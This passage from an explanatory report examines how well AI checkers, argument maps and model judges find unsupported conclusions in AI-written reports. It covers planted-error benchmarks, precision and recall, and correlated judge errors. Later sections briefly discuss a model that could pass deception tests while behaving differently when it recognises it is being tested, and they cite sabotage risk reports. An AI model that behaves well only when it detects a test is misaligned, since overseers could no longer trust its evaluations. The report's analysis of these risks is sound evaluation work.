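| Plus the expert's guidance | 0.73 | 84 | 0.55 |
| The experts with each other | 0.81 | 79 | – |

The judges' ratings matched the experts' more closely when the judges were told what an expert would expect to find, but not when the dimensions were broken into 101 items. Perhaps the judges could already roughly interpret "sufficient evidence" but lacked the subject knowledge to detect that something was missing. Someone has to supply that knowledge for each new question, which limits how much work a judge can save. Even with the guidance, these results are correlations between overall ratings, and a judge can match an expert's rating without finding the same faults.

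On DEER, reports from five deep-research systems scored between 7.1 and 7.5 for format and style but only between 4.7 and 5.6 for analytical soundness. Reasoning models without web search scored higher for soundness than the same models with it, perhaps because material from many sources can blur the structure of an argument, as Han and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.2 scored highest for soundness, but it was also the judge, so self-preference may have raised its score.

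DEER also does a little mapping when it checks sources. If a sentence has no citation, a model looks for earlier sentences that the uncited one depends on and uses their citations. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of new solar cells in the laboratory, then says in the next paragraph that greater efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. DEER checks the second claim against the source for the first. If that source doesn't mention land, the claim would fail even if it follows from the efficiency figures, because this check doesn't test inferences.

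### A map or a direct verdict

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing an explicit argument map with one strong, well-prompted model at finding unsupported conclusions in the same long reports. The nearest comparison, in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses much shorter texts. It applied the same four open models in two ways to AI-written reasoning about 40 real cases in children's urology and 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

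In the direct method, the model read the reasoning and judged each segment. In the graph method, it only labelled the relation between a set of earlier segments and a later one as entailment, weaker implied support, neutral or contradiction. An ordinary program then worked backwards from each segment, accepting it if at least one set of premises supported it and every premise in that set could be traced back to the facts of the case. Because the graph method assesses premises as a set, it treats linked premises correctly.

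Two physicians had labelled the 305 medical segments. Kohli and colleagues counted a segment as a problem if it was incorrect, inconclusive or only partly true. The table shows the percentage of problem segments and of sound segments that each method flagged.

| Model | Direct: problems flagged | Direct: sound segments flagged | Graph: problems flagged | Graph: sound segments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
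| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.7 | 5.0 | 64.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3 | 2.5 | 58.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.8 | 1.2 | 60.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 51.0 | 40.6 |

The direct judges accepted nearly everything, including most of the problems. The graph method flagged far more of the problems, and Kohli and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable. They score each method by the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of problems flagged. The direct judges scored between 0.08 and 0.37, and the graph method scored between 0.55 and 0.58.

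That measure overstates the graph's advantage, much of which came from flagging more segments overall. Flagging half of all segments at random would score 0.50. The graph also flagged over 40% of the sound segments. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the share of problems flagged and the share of sound segments flagged hardly changed, at 15.7 points with the direct method and 16.6 with the graph. For Gemma 4, the gap shrank. Problems made up 48% of all segments, and by a rough calculation from these rates, about 79% of GPT-OSS-120B's direct flags were on real problems, compared with 55% of the graph's.

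Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger direct judge, flagged 41% of the problems and 10% of the sound segments. That gap was wider than any graph achieved, and its summary score of 0.56 was close to the best graph's 0.58. On the mathematics problems, the graph raised the summary scores of the two weaker judges and slightly lowered those of the two stronger ones. Kohli and colleagues didn't build graphs with any of the commercial models, so the study can't show whether a graph would help a strong judge.

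The physicians in the test also judged whether each segment was clinically right, while the graph was used to check only whether the earlier text supported it. Flagging a true but unsupported segment would therefore count as an error, even though a reviewer looking for unsupported conclusions would want to find it. The method would also need changes for long reports, because it drops weaker support links when the premises are too far from the conclusion. In the hospital report, that could remove the link between page 12 and page 38.

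The graph did give more information about what was wrong. In the medical texts, between 38% and 46% of segments had no usable support at all, and another 6% to 10% had support that failed at an earlier step in the argument. In one case, the model recommended no further imaging for a boy on the basis of plausible but unsupported claims about his condition. The physician considered this recommendation misguided. A reviewer can see from the graph where to start checking, which isn't possible from a low overall grade alone.

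A map may also save reading time. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 students looked for the main point behind an AI system's answer and the step where rival answers diverged. They were right 82% of the time with either a graph or the raw reasoning, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 5.1 without it. The problems were short, and the students had to locate steps, not judge whether they were sound.

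For now, it seems better to use the two methods together than to choose between them. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact programs first, then solvers and model reviewers, with debate between models only for uncertain cases and human judgment for whatever remains. For a single report, a reviewer could start with a strong model's direct objections, since most of those were right in the medical test. The reviewer could then map the branches beneath the main recommendations to look for faults that the judge accepted.

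## Measuring missed faults and false alarms

Before relying on a checker, a reviewer should find out how many real faults it misses and how many of its findings are wrong. Ordinary use does not show either, because nobody has a list of the real faults in a new report. Testers usually create such a list by planting known errors in sound texts. The share of planted errors that the checker catches is its recall. Experts then judge the checker's other findings, because precision depends on those too.

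### Choices that can flatter a checker

Few texts are sound enough to use as an error-free baseline before planting errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Even if many of those flags were wrong, a tester can't assume that every finding outside the planted list is a false alarm. It helps to run the checker on the unaltered text as well. Otherwise, a checker that attaches "these results may not generalise" to every text will get credit whenever the planted error is an overgeneralisation.

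The tester also chooses the mix of errors, which largely determines the score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, their own system, Skepthical, caught 82% of general errors, such as typos and contradictions between the abstract and the body, but only 47% of misrepresented citations.

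Testing whether a checker catches unsupported conclusions requires planting faulty inferences, which is harder than changing a number. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had a model trace the chain from results to conclusions in 133 AI papers and break one step, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Three researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that 90.2% made the paper unsound. However, their chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.20, so it is unclear how many of the edits a good checker should have caught.

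Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling. None of the review programs they tested, which ran on models from 2025 or earlier, produced reviews that changed significantly more in response to the broken logic than to the harmless edits. They measured only the review's score, its tone and the number of comments on soundness, so they could have missed a review that mentioned the fault but was otherwise unchanged.

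Recall is higher when errors are obvious, but it can be hard to tell which errors a model will detect easily. Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors in their study as subtle, clear or blatant. Among general errors in the machine-learning papers, the stronger systems caught 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle group included typos, which models detect easily.

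Insertions tend to be easier to catch than deletions because the rest of the text often contradicts them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) made each of its 145 planted errors detectable by keeping the evidence that contradicted it in the paper being checked. This is fair to the checker, but it mostly tests whether the checker notices contradictions. Even so, two older open models caught only 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims.

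Finally, measuring recall requires a rule for deciding whether a comment matches a planted error. A loose rule gives credit for any complaint about the right paragraph. Alharbi's model judge required a comment to identify both the right place and the right problem, and a human agreed with 92.1% of the 63 verdicts checked. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models. A human rechecked the panel's 132 verdicts on one paper and disagreed with five, all of them cases where the panel had credited a catch. Those five credits raised the measured recall on that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%.

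### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors came from 62 categories in areas such as statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisability. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made harder errors, often by deleting text. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, and another removed the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure.

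The table shows some of the results. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Findings | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
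| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Litvak warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences of a few errors. With only 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the best system's recall runs from about 61% to 79%.

The best system made 512 findings, or about 51 per paper. If each caught error accounts for one finding, 441 others remain, and nobody checked whether they were right. They could be real faults in the original papers, quibbles or mistakes by the system. Litvak didn't measure precision, so a system could do well on this test by flagging nearly everything. Systems that made more findings generally caught more errors, but GPT-5.5 made 192 more findings without reasoning than with it and caught fewer errors.

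A model also decided which findings matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions, so some of the 71 catches may not be real matches. But Litvak had replaced errors that models caught too easily, which makes recall lower than it would be on a more typical set, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but different models found different ones. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Of the other systems, Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best model missed. It was among the strongest on study design and statistics but among the weakest on causal inference and generalisability, which matter most for unsupported conclusions.

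Pooling also produces far more to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 findings, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of pre-registration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about the omissions.

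### Why missing material is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find deletions when given both the original and the shortened text. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes, with about a tenth of the lines removed. An ordinary program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2.

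The same models were much better at finding inserted lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. When they removed lines instead, the same three scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on code changes. Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single crucial omission in a report could be hard to detect.

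Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant earlier parts of a text. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for the model to draw on. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look.

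These models are now old, and current ones may be much better at comparing two texts. But reviewers have a harder task, because they have no complete version to compare against.

One remedy is for the reviewer to supply the markers by listing, before reading the hospital report, what a sound argument for the software would need. The list might include waiting times at hospitals without the software, any staffing changes that year, and how the three hospitals were chosen. The reviewer could then have a model quote the passage that covers each item, or answer "absent". This replaces an open-ended search for gaps with a series of lookups, though it can't reveal an omission that the reviewer didn't think to list.

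### Why most findings can be wrong

A checker with good recall and a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the steps it flags if most of the steps it checks are sound. Suppose a report has 100 steps, 5 of them faulty, and the checker catches 70% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. On average, it will correctly flag $5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$ steps and wrongly flag $95 \times 0.1 = 9.5$, so its precision is $3.5/13$, or about 27%.

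In general, if a share $b$ of the steps is faulty, the checker's recall is $r$ and it flags a share $f$ of the sound steps, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

If 20 of the 100 steps were faulty, the same checker would have a precision of 64%. So precision measured on badly argued reports will overstate the checker's precision on well-argued ones.

The unflagged steps also need some caution, because on average they include 1.5 of the 5 faulty steps. If the checker catches each fault independently, the chance that it catches all five is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

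Studies also define "false-positive rate" differently. In this example, the checker flags 10% of sound steps, but 73% of its findings are false. Zubeldia and colleagues use the term for the share of findings that are false, so a rate of 10% in their study means that only 10% of findings are false, compared with 73% here.

### Second checks and correlated errors

The reviewer can add a second checker and read everything that at least one of them flags, or only what both flag. The table shows what happens with two checkers like the one above. In the rows with triage, a person examines each finding and judges it correctly 90% of the time.

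| Procedure | True findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 3.50 | 9.50 | 27% | 70% |
| Either of two independent checkers | 4.55 | 18.05 | 20% | 91% |
| Both of two independent checkers | 2.45 | 0.95 | 72% | 49% |
| Both, with errors correlated at 0.21 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 49% | 53% |
| One checker, then human triage | 3.15 | 0.95 | 77% | 63% |
| Either of two independent checkers, then human triage | 4.10 | 1.81 | 69% | 82% |

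Keeping only the findings that both checkers flag makes them far more reliable but loses half of the real faults. Having a person review one checker's findings gives more reliable results and loses fewer real faults, and the person examines only 13 steps instead of 100. Combining two checkers' findings before the review catches still more real faults, but the person then has to examine about 23 findings.

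*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the source of the 0.21, which measures how far ten model judges tend to be wrong on the same items. The table uses it as the correlation between the two checkers' flags, separately among the faulty steps and among the sound ones. Even this modest correlation cuts the precision of a double check from 72% to 49%, because the checkers share more of their false alarms. With a correlation of 1, the second checker would add nothing, which is roughly what happened when Litvak reran the same model.

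Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. The usual estimate is that $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. By this estimate, Hossain and colleagues' ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts its own panel at only 2.0 to 2.4. Choosing more accurate models doesn't solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated. It also found more correlation among models from the same developer.

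Majority voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. For fault-finding, it therefore seems better to pool the models' findings and have a person check them than to take a majority vote, because a person can reread the passage and confirm a fault that only one model found.

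Pooling checkers works best when they miss different errors. If the eleven systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would have been about 0.02, but the actual number was seven. Pooling six models on Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark also left some errors uncaught.

Using different methods may help more than adding another model. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which errors each pair of their systems caught in the astrophysics papers and found correlations from about 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the strongest systems, Skepthical and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a correlation of 0.27, and their correlation on citations and numerical errors was close to zero. Skepthical always retrieved the cited papers, whereas Claude Code never did, although it could have.

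### Precision on unaltered papers

Precision on real papers has been much higher than the 27% in the example. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes that their checker flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker's recall was 60% on 90 errors planted in papers that team members had written.

Several features of the study favour high precision. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent figures, and a second model removed doubtful findings before anyone counted them. All 60 papers had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake, so they were probably worse than average. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so only 27% of all flags identified a mistake that could affect a paper's results or mislead a reader.

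*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used outside experts and included criticisms that call for judgment. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 manuscripts that later appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals. They counted a criticism as correct if its main point was right and clear. On average, 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each paper's best human reviewer averaged 92.3%, and the worst averaged 79.1%.

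Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, so these figures cover only the criticisms it selected as most important. They don't measure how many of the 51 findings per paper from Litvak's best system were right. The experts also found it hard to agree on which criticisms were wrong. Two experts gave the same verdict on 85.8% of the criticisms that both had rated, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. They rated most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance.

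Using models instead of the experts makes precision cheaper to measure, but the results are less certain. Zubeldia and colleagues used models and some automatic checks to judge findings on the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of findings were clearly false, but this doesn't count those the judges considered ambiguous. The judges' verdicts on general issues correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when the judges matched findings to a list of planted errors.

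A tester should measure recall and precision with the same prompt, because combining the best figures from different prompts overstates how well any one checker performs. On the astrophysics papers, a short list of things to check raised GPT-5.5's recall from 60.5% to 68.9%, but the share of false findings rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. With a much longer prompt, recall was 61.3% and 3.4% of findings were false.

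### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The planted errors in the psychology benchmark may differ from those that authors make, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Litvak considers this the benchmark's most important limitation. Litvak gave the categories roughly equal weight, but the errors that systems miss could be the most common ones. Weighting each category by its natural frequency would help, but the checkers' findings can't show how common an error is if no checker can catch it.

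Planted unsupported conclusions are probably easier to detect than real ones. An author who believes that three hospitals are enough will write the whole report on that basis, so the summary, the finding on page 15 and the recommendation on page 38 will all agree. A planted overstatement usually changes only one or two passages and leaves the author's more careful wording elsewhere, so a checker can catch the mismatch without judging the inference. Planted errors can also be harder to detect than real ones, because a single altered word in a sound paper may matter less than a mistake that runs through the whole argument.

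*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses claims that people labelled in 300 real papers, rather than planted errors. Its system checks claims against the literature, the derivations and, where possible, the results of running the reviewed paper's code. It identified 76.4% of the claims that the annotators considered flawed or questionable, and wrongly passed 6.8% as supported. A single model call identified 43.7% and wrongly passed 29.6%.

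These figures have their own bias, because the list of faults contains only those the annotators recognised. The annotators also started from claims that FactReview's software had extracted, although they could add others. Human reviewers don't provide a complete list either. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%.

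The flawed reports used to test DREAM contained deliberate faults. An organisation that regularly reviews AI-written reports could build a better test from natural faults in its own files. It could collect conclusions that its experts have already found to be unsupported, then run the checker on the original reports without giving it their findings. These faults would come from the right kind of document, but the test would omit any that the experts missed. The sample would also be small. If the checker caught 14 of 20 known faults, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 48% to 85%.

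## Vetting AI-written strategy and alignment research

An organisation can only test a checker on faults that occurred naturally if its experts agree on which past conclusions were unsupported. Experts often disagree about AI strategy and alignment research. AI strategy is the study of what governments and companies should do about advanced AI, and alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. People may also have to act on an AI-written report in these fields long before they can see whether its advice was good.

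### Why these reports are harder to check

A health authority that buys scheduling software can measure waiting times a year later. A government that delays a powerful AI model to prevent a disaster in 2035 has to wait much longer to see the result. If no disaster happens, it still won't know whether the delay was the reason.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the true answer and there is no widely accepted way of settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a given AI system is conscious is one example. Many reports mix such questions with ordinary ones. For example, an alignment paper may describe a well-run experiment and then use a conceptual argument to get from the result to a claim about the model's goals.

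Models do much better when there is a result to measure. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike a strategy report, each of those tasks ended in a score.

Here is a made-up argument from an AI-written alignment report about a model called M:

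- In 500 tests, M never tried to deceive its overseers.
- So M is aligned.
- An aligned model can safely do alignment research with little supervision.
- Therefore the company should give M most of its alignment research next year.

The steps in this argument may rely on different meanings of "aligned". If it means "well behaved in tests", the first step is easy, but the claim about safe research needs more support. If it means "does what its developers intend even when nobody is checking", the claim about safe research is more plausible, but 500 tests may not show that M is aligned. "Waiting time" also changed meaning in the hospital report, but there a reviewer could find out which time the hospitals had measured. Experts dispute what "aligned" should mean, so the reviewer has to write out the definition that each step needs.

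The recommendation also depends on a forecast of what M will be working on next year, and on a value judgment about how much risk the company should accept in return for faster research. The report might support the recommendation with an analogy to new employees, whom companies give more independence once they have proved reliable.

### What a map can expose and what needs an expert

Mapping the argument helps with each of these problems, but only up to a point:

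| Part of the argument | What a map can show | What an expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed terms | "Aligned" needs different definitions in two steps | Which definition the tests bear on |
| Test results | The step from tests to real use has a missing premise | Whether a deceptive model could have passed these tests |
| Forecasts | A combined event has a higher probability than one of its parts | Whether the probabilities are reasonable |
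| Analogies | The conclusion depends on one particular similarity | Whether the two cases are alike in that respect |
| Objections | The report raises an objection and never answers it | Whether it omits an objection that is well known in the field |

The analogy with employees assumes that good behaviour under supervision predicts good behaviour without it as well for M as it does for people. A reviewer with no background in AI can identify this premise and see that the report doesn't defend it, but judging whether the premise is true takes someone who knows how models like M behave when they can tell they are being tested.

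Reviewers can check whether forecasts are consistent without knowing what will happen. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCoRD, a dataset that tests language models for this kind of consistency. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability of A, and another copy the probability of A and B together. The second estimate should never be higher. A report fails the same test if it gives a 20% chance of a treaty by 2030 and a 30% chance of a treaty by then that also limits computing power.

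A map also shows how forecasts combine. Suppose a plan works only if four things happen, and the report gives each an 80% chance. If they are independent, the plan has about a 41% chance of working, so a report that calls each of them likely and then calls success likely has overstated its conclusion. If they tend to happen together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 80%. If they are independent and any one of them would be enough, the chance is over 99%. The reviewer therefore has to know whether the premises are linked, meaning that the conclusion needs all of them, before combining their probabilities.

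No expert can settle value judgments for the reader. An argument map can show that a recommendation rests only on facts and forecasts and lacks a premise about what matters. The people who will act on the report then have to decide whether they accept the missing premise. They may also agree with every claim in the map and still disagree about the conclusion, like the panellists who gave different weight to theoretical arguments about an intelligence explosion.

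### Rating objections to an argument

Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to judge arguments about conceptual questions than to judge the conclusions, especially when earlier arguments are available for context. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being, is that it works poorly when amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection is sensible but nearly irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases.

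The team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this idea to build LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a test of how well models judge such arguments. LMCA has 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings, on topics including decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Raters score each argument on seven scales, including centrality (how much the position depends on the point it attacks), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness and an overall rating.

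One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0 to 0.05 out of 1, because reporting somebody's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another objection is that the second premise amounts to saying that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The experts rated that one 0.95 to 1. Both objections are clear, sound plausible and attack the central step, so a reviewer has to work through the logic to tell which one is right.

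Correct objections can also be minor. One objection to a text praising approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is that voters may still have to think strategically. Four experts gave it at least 0.96 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, partly because the text had other points in its favour. A checker that reports 50 correct but minor objections would waste a lot of the reviewer's time. Separate scores for correctness and centrality would help to sort them.

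A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. That estimate comes partly from around 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. But Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments in the dataset, and many had no second rater, so for most of the dataset the experts' average is close to one person's opinion.

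The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA (60% of the total) with ACCoRD and a test of decision theory (20% each). In the scores Cooper and colleagues published for 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. It must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling, but they expect models to start reaching it in about a year. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of questions correctly on the decision theory test, which has right answers.

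High scores may partly reflect shortcuts. Cooper and colleagues warn that models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak objections in an earlier version of LMCA, while the researchers' own long objections were nearly always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style. In the same study, letting 2025 models "think" before answering made little difference to their ratings. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained models to think mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify.

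In LMCA, the model only has to rate an objection that somebody has already written to a short position. Finding a gap in a long report is a different skill. A reviewer of the report about M would first have to notice that "aligned" changes meaning, perhaps across twenty pages, and a model that is excellent at rating that objection could still fail to raise it.

Researchers can also use the dataset to test whether models write good objections. One model writes a new objection to a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the human ratings of existing objections to the same position. According to Cooper and colleagues, these ratings are fairly accurate. A reviewer could borrow the method by having several models look for gaps in a report and another model rate what they find. However, a new report wouldn't come with human-rated objections to guide the ratings.

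### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

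Before these discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Agreement reached 68% for preferences a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of them. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

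The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, and the lowest scored 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though they were two of the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

These figures are hard to compare directly. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The filtering also favoured the human figure, because it kept cases that at least one researcher thought were clear. The 77% therefore describes how researchers did on fairly clear cases after a discussion, and 53% is a better guide to one researcher's first reading of an ordinary proposal.

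One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to form an impression but not to check whether an experiment would support its conclusion. The models' answers were also short, averaging at most a few thousand tokens including reasoning. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Of the five models in that comparison, only Fable 5 improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

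Some of the models' errors came from using the wrong criterion. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. Changing the order of the proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

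A model could score perfectly on TASTE without being able to recognise an unsupported conclusion. A researcher may prefer one proposal because its topic is more important, even though the other's method is better justified. Two proposals can also share the same gap. For example, if both plan to measure deception in tests that M can easily recognise as tests, one may still be clearly better, but neither would support a conclusion about how M behaves in real use.

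### Approving weak research plans

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can judge whether a conclusion is supported. It gave 12 models research plans and asked whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. The 1,099 plans came from papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental design in nearly the original wording and left out the results.

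Ho and colleagues labelled the plans using the conference reviewers' scores for soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 plans labelled as sound and 458 as weak. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak plans on average. With a strict prompt to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong and well justified, they approved only 19.9% of the weak plans, but they also rejected most of the sound ones. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the models rejected.

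| Model | Standard prompt: weak rejected | Standard prompt: sound rejected | Strict prompt: weak rejected | Strict prompt: sound rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 25.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 | 1.9 | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 39.3 | 23.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 80.1 | 63.8 |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling weak plans from sound ones. The gap between the rejection rates for weak and sound plans was about 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. But individual models differed a lot. The strict prompt widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 25 points to 39, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything under it. A reviewer who wants a stricter checker should therefore first test the prompt on some plans or arguments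 known to be sound.

These rates also show that an approval is little evidence of a plan's quality. About 42% of the plans in the benchmark were weak, compared with about 37% of those that an average model approved with the standard prompt. A rejection under the strict prompt was almost as uninformative, since only 47% of the rejected plans were weak.

The labels are imperfect, because the conference reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked some down for problems that weren't visible in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results or the earlier labels. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers considered weak. Only one researcher judged each plan. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the strongest current ones may do better.

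A plan for a machine-learning experiment is also easier to judge than a strategy report. It has a stated hypothesis and a method, and reviewers know the common mistakes, such as comparing a new system with a poor baseline. The argument for giving M most of a company's alignment research has no such standard form.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Some authors lay out their argument in a standard form, such as a safety case, which engineers have long used. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. It supports this with more specific claims, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence for each. Many safety cases also record doubts, which some engineers call defeaters, and the author's answers to them. This is close to an argument map that includes objections, so the reviewer doesn't have to extract the argument.

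AI companies now publish documents that serve a similar purpose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk that misaligned autonomous actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

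METR's later reviews are useful examples for other reviewers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, summarises Anthropic's case and then assesses the information and the analytical rigour separately. This lets a reviewer find that the evidence is clear but the reasoning is weak, or the reverse. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about risks from automated research, and published a second version of that review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An earlier verdict may no longer apply after an author revises an argument.

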